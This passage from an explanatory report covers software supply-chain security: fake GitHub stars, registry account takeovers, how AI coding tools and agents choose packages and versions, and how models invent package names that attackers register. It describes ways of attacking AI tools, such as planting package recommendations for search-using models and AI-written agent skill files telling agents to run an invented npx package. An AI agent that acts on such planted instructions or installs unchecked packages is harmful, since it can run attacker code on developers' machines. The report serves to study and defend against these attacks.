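The tool looked for two patterns. The first was an account that starred one repository, did almost nothing else and went quiet. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half of those accounts within 30 days. Ordinary users rarely star the same repositories in such a short period, but a seller who promises quick delivery can hardly avoid it.

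Either pattern can match innocent users, and fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. So the researchers counted a repository as running a campaign only if more than 10% of all its stars were fake and, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. The tool found six million suspected fake stars, and the stricter test left 3.81 million of them across 18,617 repositories, an average of about 200 each.

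There is no list of known fake stars to check this against, but two tests support it. The tool found 81% of the repositories in a malware network that other researchers had exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it identified had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or automated cryptocurrency trading, and were probably malware. Of the surviving repositories the researchers examined, they classified about 23% as spam or phishing. Another 17% concerned AI and 13% blockchain, fields in which young companies may want to impress investors. The problem grew quickly in 2024, and in July about one in six repositories that received 50 or more stars had a fake-star campaign.

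Bought stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was followed a month later by a 0.07% rise in real stars, compared with 0.36% after the same rise in real stars. After two months, the effect of fake stars was slightly negative. Only 229 of the repositories had published packages in a registry, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. When the security company Socket built the detector into its product, the detector raised alerts for 283 of two million customer software inventories.

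Up to the end of 2024, fake stars had rarely led anyone to install a bad dependency. Buyers used them mainly to lure people who download programs straight from GitHub, and the study found no sign that anyone had used them to gain control of an existing project. But a few hundred stars are weak evidence, and He and colleagues advise against relying on star counts alone for any important decision.

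Download counts have a more basic flaw because they include automated downloads, as in the `function-flag` case, and anyone can write a script to add more. Researchers have studied this deliberate inflation much less than fake stars, so nobody can say how common it is. Faking activity on a registry is certainly easy. AWS found over 150,000 npm packages from one campaign of "token farming", in which people publish packages in bulk to collect cryptocurrency rewards meant for open-source developers. High download counts have also made malicious agent skills (downloadable instructions for AI agents) look popular.

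A list of well-known projects that depend on a package is harder to fake than either number, because an attacker would have to persuade those projects' maintainers to depend on it. The list still would not have helped anyone spot the problem with event-stream or axios, because both had thousands of genuine dependents.

### Stronger logins and shorter-lived tokens

Registries have responded mainly by making accounts harder to steal. With two-factor login, a stolen password is not enough to get into an account. After a series of takeovers of accounts without it, GitHub announced that everyone who contributes code on its site would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. PyPI has required it for publishing since the start of 2024.

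The chalk attack showed that one-time codes don't stop phishing, since a person who types a password into a fake site will type the code there too. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub said it would phase out one-time codes on npm in favour of FIDO, a standard for security keys and passkeys. A FIDO login works only on the website where the device was registered, so the fake site in the chalk attack, `npmjs.help`, could not have captured a usable one. PyPI recommends such keys but does not require them.

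GitHub also planned to restrict tokens, the stored credentials that let a program publish without a person logging in. It would retire npm's oldest type, make the others expire sooner and stop tokens from publishing packages by default. heise online's *After major npm attack* reports that maintainers who publish from their own computers would have to use two-factor login. The LiteLLM case supports restricting tokens. PyPI already required two-factor login, but the attackers had a long-lived publishing token and didn't need to log in. LiteLLM has since begun moving to trusted publishing, which uses short-lived tokens.

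Nobody knows how many takeovers these measures have prevented, because failed attacks rarely make the news, but takeovers still happen. A security key protects against fake websites, but an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer, as in the axios case, may be able to use an open session. Malware can still exploit a short-lived token by using it immediately, as in the TanStack attack. In August 2026, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that one compromised GitHub account had spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages.

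### Pay and support for maintainers

None of these login rules would have stopped Jia Tan or right9ctrl, who used accounts of their own. In 2018 Tarr suggested that companies could pay maintainers or, as he preferred, that the people who depend on a package could help maintain it. Snyk similarly argued that support from even a small share of event-stream's users could have prevented the takeover.

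Since then, AWS and other organisations have jointly put $12.5 million into defending open-source software. In 2026, AWS also joined the Linux Foundation and others in Akrites, a project to protect critical packages from attacks that use AI. Alpha-Omega, a funding programme for open-source security, pays for the two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's maintainers during the attack.

Paid registry staff can remove malware, help a project replace its stolen credentials and build better tools. One of PyPI's tools automatically quarantines a package when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined `telnyx`, which attackers compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM, but the malware stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than on LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine therefore doesn't guarantee a quick response.

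The evidence for paying maintainers themselves is weaker. Money might have helped Collin, who was overstretched, and Tarr, who had lost interest. But LiteLLM had a company behind it, with a chief executive and a chief technology officer, and a compromised scanner could still read its publishing credentials. Pay gives maintainers more time, but they still have to spend some of it on security.

Help from a second maintainer may matter as much as money. When the lead maintainer of axios lost control of the account, DigitalBrainJS could raise the alarm, but event-stream had nobody left with the rights to step in. A tired maintainer looking for such help still has to judge whether a volunteer is genuine, and Collin had worked with Jia Tan for over a year before handing over a release.

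## How do AI coding tools choose packages and versions?

Until recently, developers chose every package listed in a project's manifest, though not the packages that those depended on. AI tools now choose many of the listed packages. Some tools only write code for a developer to copy, while coding agents also run commands, including those that install packages.

### Recalling, searching and installing

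A language model without other tools chooses packages based on its training data, which includes a great deal of public code. It writes the package name that usually appears in similar code, without checking the registry, the download count, the maintainer's record or any list of known flaws. Popularity still affects the result because popular packages appear more often in the training data, but changes in popularity after training ended have no effect. The developer has to type the install command and can look up the package first.

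Other tools search first, and add documentation, forum posts or registry pages to the model's input. A registry page can confirm that a package exists and give its newest version. A forum post shows only that somebody recommended the package, and an attacker can plant one. The developer still types the command, but may not know what the suggestion is based on. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), a paper on planting such recommendations, notes that most web chat tools don't show their sources in detail by default.

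A coding agent may recall a package name or search for one before installing the package itself. A plain `npm install express` uses the registry only to look up the name and the newest release. A person can step in when the agent asks for permission to run the command. If the user has approved all install commands in advance, the next chance to step in is usually when someone reviews the agent's pull request, and by then the package's code may already have run on the developer's machine. None of these steps requires the agent to check where a package came from or read its code.

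### How much do agents install?

Bloom Security, which found the SlugFest flaw, has published figures from dozens of organisations. Adebayo reports that, according to Bloom, AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company device and close to 350 on a developer's machine. For a developer who works 160 hours a month, that is about one package every 27 minutes. Transitive dependencies would add to these totals.

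These are a security vendor's own numbers, and they are hard to reconcile. Bloom also reports two or three direct installations a day on developer machines, which comes to only 60 to 90 a month. The higher total makes sense if that rate is per agent, since developer machines can run five or more agents. The totals may also count the same package each time an agent reinstalls it. The totals suggest that agents install too much for anyone to vet package by package, but they don't measure how many new packages a company has come to depend on.

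Pull requests give a better idea of what agents add to projects permanently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five agents wrote for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new dependency. Those 345 added 2,128 dependencies in total, 75% of which had a stated version or version range.

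*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined the same collection and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang counted. The newer study covered more languages and about a quarter more pull requests, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two teams' programs probably recognised additions differently. Twist and Zhang's count may well be too low, since they found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests.

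Singla and colleagues also checked whether each added or updated version had a flaw that was already public when the pull request was opened:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Of those, a fixed version already existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of those, the fix needed a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |

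AI coding agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did, and fixing those choices more often required a disruptive major upgrade. Overall, agents fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659.

The last comparison is limited because Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and the people had similar tasks. The people's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so the human sample probably contains more pull requests made solely to update dependencies. People and agents also introduced similar numbers of critical flaws, 305 and 290. The difference in how often they picked a flawed version is real but less than one percentage point.

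### The same few packages

Ye and colleagues asked models to complete a line of Python beginning with `import`, under a comment that called for a machine-learning package. In 100 trials, DeepSeek-v3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. These trials used the setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's output, which makes repeated answers likely, but the researchers report that more random settings hardly increased the variety.

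*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, giving eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a package. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Each of the eight used only 32 to 39 different packages, although more than 7,000 Python packages had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have needed many more.

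Using a package when a task doesn't need it is better evidence of habit. The models used NumPy, a package for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. When the researchers asked each model 100 times to start a database project, every model used the package SQLAlchemy at least 99 times. The packages that models recommended as best often differed from the ones they used in their code.

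AI coding tools show similar preferences among paid services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which models favoured particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced the services in existing code without being asked.

Agents working in real projects seem to choose from a wider range of packages. The 2,128 new dependencies that Twist and Zhang counted came from 1,119 different packages. Much of this variety came from a few pull requests that created whole new projects, but agents in existing projects may also follow the team's example, since they can see which packages it already uses.

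For a single team, a tool's tendency to choose familiar packages is mostly helpful. A package that appears throughout the training data almost certainly exists and isn't new, and most malware is in new packages. The main drawback is collective. If most tools recommend the same package, one flaw or stolen account affects more projects, and attackers have more reason to target it. Twist and colleagues add that newer packages may struggle to find users, especially if future models are trained on code written by today's models.

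Familiarity makes a package like NumPy a safer choice than an obscure alternative, but a team can still be worse off when a model adds it to a task that doesn't need it, because leaving it out would be safer.

### A version number from memory

A model can choose the right package and still name a bad version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a task requiring `cryptography`, a Python package for encryption. The model wrote plausible code and noted beside the import that the version should be 41.0.3.

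Suppose a developer follows that note and runs `pip install cryptography==41.0.3`. PyPI has that version, so the installation succeeds. The package is the one the developer meant, comes from its real maintainers, and has the correct hash. But version 41.0.3 has seven known CVEs, which only a vulnerability scan would reveal.

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. They gave the questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one prompt they asked for a version number in a comment beside each import, and in the other they asked for a `requirements.txt` file, a common Python manifest. They then looked up each version on PyPI and in a database of known flaws, and tried to install it.

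The form of the request mattered more than the model. In comments, the models gave versions for 26.83% to 95.18% of the packages they used, compared with 6.45% to 59.19% in manifests. GPT-5.4 had both the highest rate in comments and the lowest in manifests.

When models wrote package versions in comments, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks included at least one version with a known CVE, depending on the model. About two thirds of the vulnerable versions had a flaw of high or critical severity. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

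These results partly reflect the design of the test. PinTrace includes only packages with at least one recorded flaw. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in it. In the manifest test, GPT-5.4 left out most versions, and 28.1% of its tasks counted as exposed, compared with 46.2% when it wrote versions in comments. So even the newest releases would have left many tasks exposed, and the model's older choices added perhaps 18 percentage points. Also, not every CVE affects the generated code.

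### Why models agree on old releases

The models often chose the same version of a package. For `requests`, a package for making web requests, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 releases of it. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. One vulnerable release can therefore end up in many unrelated projects, even if they used different companies' models.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. A release that has been out for years appears in many more tutorials, answers and manifests than a recent one, so a model is more likely to reproduce its version number. People have also had more time to find flaws in it. The training data may include advisories about those flaws, but models evidently don't reliably connect them with the version numbers they write.

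The dates fit this explanation. The typical version a model named was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. Newer training data doesn't automatically lead to newer versions. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training data, which ran to January 2026, but it also had the largest gap, and half of the versions it named dated from June 2023 or earlier.

Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing a model's training data. Their questions may also have led the models to choose older versions, since three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022. They also overstate the agreement between models. They report that all ten models chose Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in their results, but it was released too recently for most of the models to have learned it. It is probably one of the versions the researchers filled in themselves.

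Old versions also cause failures that a developer can see. Python 3.12 removed a component that many older packages need during installation. On a separate set of programming tasks where models gave versions in comments, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed a compatibility check under Python 3.10, but only 34% passed under 3.12. About 11% of the versions that models gave in comments could not be found on PyPI. A common example was `opencv-python` 4.8.0, because the package's real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. Installing that version produces an error, while `cryptography` 41.0.3 installs without one.

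Moving to a safer version can be difficult because it may require a major upgrade. Wang and colleagues found that for 95% of the vulnerable versions in PinTrace, every release with the same major version number had at least one known CVE. Singla and colleagues found that only 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a major upgrade, but they looked just for a fix to the vulnerabilities known when the agent made the change. Wang and colleagues looked for a release with no known vulnerabilities, which is harder to find.

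### Safety instructions and outside data

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem by changing the prompt. In one version they told the models to avoid releases with known CVEs. In another they supplied a version for each package, normally the newest release with no known flaw. The table shows the share of tasks exposed to a known CVE for four of the ten models:

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid CVEs | Given a version |
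|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The safety instruction made almost no difference. It reduced exposure by at most 2.2 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. A model that can't recall which releases are flawed can't follow the instruction, however clear it is. Supplying a version reduced exposure for every model, so the models could use the information once they had it.

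Some exposure to known flaws remained, because about 9% of the packages had no release without them and the models added packages that weren't on the list. The supplied versions were also much easier to install. On the separate programming tasks, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers that passed the compatibility check rose from 16% to 90%. Adding extracts from each package's documentation helped little further.

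PinTrace covers only Python and uses one answer per question. It leaves out coding agents, longer conversations and the built-in instructions of code editors. Its results therefore apply to models working from memory, and an agent that can look up the current version in the registry may do much better.

### When an agent can look the version up

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested this in October with two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted 60 tasks three times. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning any package. The researchers counted a version as stale if the agent's choice ruled out the newest release.

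| Where the package came from | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

The perfect scores for npm and PyPI came mostly from the install commands, which look up the newest release automatically. (The npm result rests on only nine Opus runs and eight DeepSeek runs.) GitHub Actions has no such command. Its workflows refer to shared components by name and version, and both agents wrote these from memory. For example, they used version 4 of `actions/checkout` when the newest release was 7.0.1.

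Those workflow files account for much of the overall stale share. Without them, it would be about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Most of the remaining difference between the agents came from Java, where Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

Looking a version up didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, its lookup returned 26.7.0 as the newest release of a database connector, but it still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents usually chose an older release of the Kotlin programming language for a project that had to run on an old version of Java, and the study counted those as stale too.

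The agents also avoided many packages. In 34 of its 180 runs, Opus finished the task without declaring or using any dependency. A team that replaces a small package with a few lines of generated code no longer has to trust the package's maintainer, but it has to maintain that code itself.

Sharma and colleagues didn't check the stale versions for CVEs, and a slightly old release may be safe. Their tool, YUL, blocks stale versions and gives the agent a version to use instead. Among runs that started with a stale version, agents using YUL ended up on the newest release in 93% of the Opus runs and 96% of the DeepSeek runs. But a rule like this would have directed agents to the malicious axios 1.14.1 during the three hours when it was the newest release. The version data in PinTrace's mitigation test might not have prevented this either, because no advisory covered the release at first, though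 a cooldown would have blocked it.

### Generated workflows and web links

Workflow files deserve particular care, as the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks showed. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) ran a much larger test that covered GitHub Actions workflows, packages in five programming languages and links to outside web resources. They turned Stack Overflow questions into 439,138 prompts for four GPT and Llama models and checked the answers for eleven supply-chain threats.

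All eleven threats appeared. The models recommended outdated and vulnerable components, and they invented package names, web domains and GitHub accounts that an attacker could register. They did worst on workflow components, and most of the ones they recommended didn't exist. For some real components, they recommended versions open to *version reuse*, in which someone attaches an existing version label to different code. A workflow that refers to a component by its label can then run that code without any change to the workflow file. Referring to the exact commit avoids this, so YUL suggests commits for GitHub Actions.

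Li and Gao tested these older models without the search and install tools that agents now have. The agents in the YUL study named real workflow components, though its tasks were built around the most popular ones. Outdated version numbers were still a problem a year later.

Li and Gao also tried a defence that relies only on the model. They asked it to confirm that each package in its answer existed and then rewrite the code, which roughly halved the rate of invented packages. This worked better than PinTrace's safety instruction, perhaps because models are more accurate about whether a package exists than about whether a particular release has a flaw. They also proposed placing a program between the model and the developer to check each component against outside sources.

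## How often do AI models invent package names, and who registers them?

AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. This does little damage while the name is unregistered, because the install command fails. But anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and if an attacker uploads malware under the invented name, the same command installs it.

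In April 2025, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation combined "AI slop" with "typosquatting" to coin "slopsquatting", the practice of registering package names that AI models invent. The victim has copied the AI tool's answer correctly, or has let a coding agent run the command, so there is no typing mistake to notice, as there is with typosquatting.

### Where the invented names come from

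A language model generates a package name like any other text, by adding one likely fragment after another. Most package names combine a few familiar words, so the model can produce a plausible name that nobody has published.

Models sometimes invent a package name by blending two real ones. `jscodeshift` is a general tool for rewriting JavaScript code, and `react-codemod` is a collection of such rewrites for React. An AI model combined them into `react-codeshift`, which did not exist until a researcher registered it in January 2026.

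Another common error is to confuse a package with the module inside it, since the name developers install can differ from the name they write in their code. The Python package `tabula-py` extracts tables from PDF files and is loaded with `import tabula`. A model trained on many copies of this line may tell the developer to run `pip install tabula`. That command works, but it installs an unrelated package for laying out tables as plain text, last updated in November 2012 (Schipper, 2026, *Slopsquatting*).

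The largest study of these errors is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. Of the 76,489 different names that models invented for Python, about 8.7% were real npm packages, so the model had confused Python with JavaScript. Only 133 matched packages deleted from PyPI, although the researchers had expected many such matches because a model could have learned the names before the packages were deleted.

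Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many characters they would have to add, remove or replace to turn each name into the nearest real one. The count was one or two for 13.4% of the names and six or more for 48.6%. An attacker therefore can't find most of these names by misspelling popular packages, as a typosquatter would, and has to prompt the models instead. It is still unclear why the models generate these particular names.

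### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI's GPT series and 13 whose weights anyone can download. They prompted them with questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They then compared the packages the models named with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

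The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) the package did not exist. That rate indicates how often users would encounter the error. Many of the mentions repeated the same invented name, so an attacker would have 205,474 distinct names to choose from.

The 19.7% average combines two groups with very different rates. The GPT models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. The open models invented 21.7%, and the lowest rate among them was 13.63%. Most of the models were open, so the overall average is a poor guide to the commercial tools that many developers were using. The models are also now more than two years old, although Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, still presented the average as current in August.

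Spracklen and colleagues regard their rates as minimums, because some invented names may already have been on the registries' lists and so counted as real. But their method may also have raised the rates, because a model asked to list packages may name some that its code never uses. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers got most of the names by asking the models. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then gave it the original task and asked which packages that would require.

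### Why repetition makes the error exploitable

Registering an invented package name helps an attacker only if the name they collect today is likely to appear in somebody else's answer next month. If a model invented a different name every time, an attacker could register thousands and still have little chance of guessing the next one.

To find out, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. They used four of the models and only Python:

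| How often the same invented name came back | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| All ten times | 43% |
| One to nine times | 18% |
| Never | 39% |

The models therefore produced 43% of the invented names about as reliably as correct answers. An attacker could ask a model ordinary programming questions, note which of the suggested packages don't exist, then ask again and keep the names that recur. Lowering the randomness of the model's output doesn't solve the problem, because some invented names are the model's most likely output.

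The test repeated each prompt word for word, which other users are unlikely to do. It shows that a model often repeats its errors when given the same prompt, but not that differently worded questions lead to the same invented name. The attacker also has to know which model the victims use, because 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

### Five newer models

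Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models and the same prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers in all. In November, Churilov checked the names again and published corrected results:

| Model | Invented share of all mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
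|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The rates in the last column are lower than those in the first because many answers mention no outside package. They also depend on how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts.

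DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in this group, is no worse than its commercial rivals, so the 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. The commercial models' rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for the GPT models in 2024, which suggests they have hardly improved. However, the two studies are only loosely comparable, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists. If asking for lists produces more invented names, the newer models may have improved less than the figures suggest, or even got worse.

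All five models now invent package names more often for Python than for JavaScript. In 2024 JavaScript had the higher rate, with 21.3% of package mentions invented, against 15.8% for Python. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are harder to learn, because package names follow several styles and often differ from the names of the modules inside. That explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it.

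### Names that all five models invent

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These made up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Each appeared about 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for each of the others.

This partly fills the gap left by the earlier repeat test. Each model saw each prompt only once, so a name that appears 26 times across five models probably came up in answers to several different questions. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of all five models without knowing which model each user had chosen.

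Of the 104 invented names that models share, 54 are one character away from a real package, so these names seem to be closer to real ones than invented names were in 2024. Churilov thinks models learn the shared names from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. If so, no single company can remove the problem at its source.

Attackers can't use all of the names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix owned by an organisation, and only that organisation can publish under it, as with TanStack and `@tanstack/`. The security company Socket judged that an outsider could register the other 12. PyPI blocks some names and treats certain similar spellings as identical. Its staff found that these rules left 41 names open to registration on an earlier, longer version of the list, but nobody has repeated that check for the current 88.

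### How better checking lowered the figures

Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher. They relied on lists of package names from 2025, but the models answered the prompts in April 2026, so the lists lacked any packages published in between.

The November version looks up each name directly in the registries. It checks in two ways, repeats both checks at least 12 hours later, and counts the name as missing only if all four checks agree. If the package exists, the date of its first release shows whether it already existed when the model named it or the model invented the name and somebody later registered it.

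Across the five models, the number of invented mentions fell from 7,955 to 6,363:

| Why a mention no longer counts | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| A correct import line for a real package with a different name | 906 |
| A name that the registry would not accept | 305 |
| A package that already existed when the model answered | 299 |
| Unclear cases and other corrections | 82 |

Most of the fall came from correct code that the first version had counted as errors, and less came from the out-of-date lists. A line like `import tabula` is correct even though the package is called `tabula-py`, so it shouldn't count as an error unless the model also gives the wrong name to install. Churilov's list of such pairs covers about 1,157 common modules, so rarer ones may still inflate the results a little.

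A model can also recommend a real package that is the wrong one, which is harder to measure than an invented name. If it recommends `tabula` to someone who needs `tabula-py`, a check against the registry finds no error because `tabula` exists. Schipper looked up four names that a paper from August 2026 had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. Rates of invented names therefore leave out some of the cases in which an AI tool sends a developer to the wrong package.

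### Much higher rates elsewhere

Other studies from 2026 report rates several times as high. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models with no special protection invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Some of these models were very small. One with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) invented nearly half of the packages it named. The average also depends on the counting rules, and would have been 32.3% if the researchers had mistaken parts of Python's built-in library for missing packages.

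So the 4% or 5% figure applies to leading models, not to every model someone might run on a laptop. Churilov gives the same caveat about smaller and older models.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and found that 22.23% of their 48,494 mentions of Rust packages were invented. Commercial models did no better than open ones, and larger models did no better than small ones. However, the 22.23% figure is much too high.

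In 45.47% of the invented mentions, the model treated part of an existing library as a separate package. Excluding these would lower the rate to about 12%. The extraction program may also have made mistakes. Half of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust types with a stray *t* in front, which looks like the remains of a tab character. Zheng and colleagues also stress that mentioning a package in Rust source code doesn't install it. The developer first has to add it to the manifest, and a search at that point may reveal the error.

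### What nobody has measured

The most important limit of Churilov's study is that the models worked from memory. They could not search the web or query the registry, and they did not run any commands. Many developers now use coding agents that can do all three, and Churilov notes that looking packages up might eliminate the problem. The October test of Claude Code and OpenCode described earlier doesn't show whether it would, because it counted outdated versions, not invented names.

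Agents may do better, because an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right name. But if an attacker has already registered the missing name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

Some other choices in the study could have raised or lowered the rates. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the results look too good. GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning set to the minimum to save money. The study counted only names in `pip install` and `npm install` commands, so it missed those in manifests or in commands for other tools. All five models date from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

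### Who registers the names

Churilov registered none of the names but checked in November whether anyone else had. In the roughly six months since the models produced them, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%.

| What the 25 packages turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Packages with files that nobody has examined for this study | 22 |
| Malware, since removed by npm | 1 |
| Empty packages, one of them described as a reservation | 2 |

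The number of malicious registrations could therefore be anywhere between one and 23. Some of the 22 are probably ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name, which is quite likely when a name sounds natural. Researchers also register such names to keep attackers from getting them.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and Socket. A day later, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. This created an unplanned test of whether attackers look for such lists. If they do, they should have registered the published names more often than the others.

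People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Churilov also made a stricter comparison with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented and that were similar in length and frequency to the published ones. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a jump from 1% to about 10%. The list was also easy to miss, and people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. A well-known list might attract far more attention. Spracklen and colleagues share theirs only with researchers whose identity they can verify.

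Churilov also found that the models recommend at least 23 names that had carried malware before the test began. Thirteen are on npm, which has replaced the malware with empty placeholders, so attackers can't register the names. The other ten were on PyPI, which has deleted the packages. The study can't show whether the models learned these names from other people's code or invented them independently.

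### What 100 requests would bring

Suppose that a developer asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for code 100 times, without letting it search. At 2.34% of answers, about two will contain an invented name. If each of those answers contains one such name, and each name has a 1.1% chance of belonging to somebody within six months, then

- 100 × 0.0234 = 2.34 invented names
- 2.34 × 25 ÷ 2,282 ≈ 0.026 names that somebody has registered
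- 2.34 × 1 ÷ 2,282 ≈ 0.001 names that somebody is known to have registered with malware

That is about a 1 in 40 chance of encountering a registered name and a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering known malware. If all 22 unexamined packages were malicious, the chance of encountering malware would be nearly 1 in 40. In either case, the developer would still have to install the package.

The estimate treats all invented names as equally likely to appear, but some appear far more often than others. An attacker would register the common ones, and a single registration could raise the risk for many people. The estimate also leaves out attackers who acted before April 2026, because a name that was already registered when the model suggested it counts as an existing package. The most successful slopsquatting would therefore be missing from these figures.

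The rate also varies by programming language. Haiku invented package names in 4.15% of its answers to Python questions and 0.69% of its answers to JavaScript questions. Tools that search might reduce both rates.

Although the risk to each developer is tiny, an attacker who picks the right name can still profit. A million such requests would produce over 23,000 answers with an invented name. Registering a package is free, and Churilov's whole test cost about $1,160 in model usage fees.

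### Two names that researchers registered first

The first well-known test of the attack used the name `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool that users ran by typing `huggingface-cli` but installed from a package called `huggingface_hub`. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models' answers included instructions to install a `huggingface-cli` package, which did not exist. Lanyado later uploaded an empty package under that name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included the package.

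The case shows that a wrong name can spread into real projects, but not how many people got the name from an AI model. Anyone who knew the command could have guessed that the package had the same name. The download total also includes automated requests, and there is no way to tell from an empty package who wanted it.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented package name `react-codeshift` to its source. On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-written agent skills to a public GitHub repository in a single change. At least two of these instruction files told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. Because `npx` downloads a package and runs it straight away, an attacker who registered the name wouldn't need an install script.

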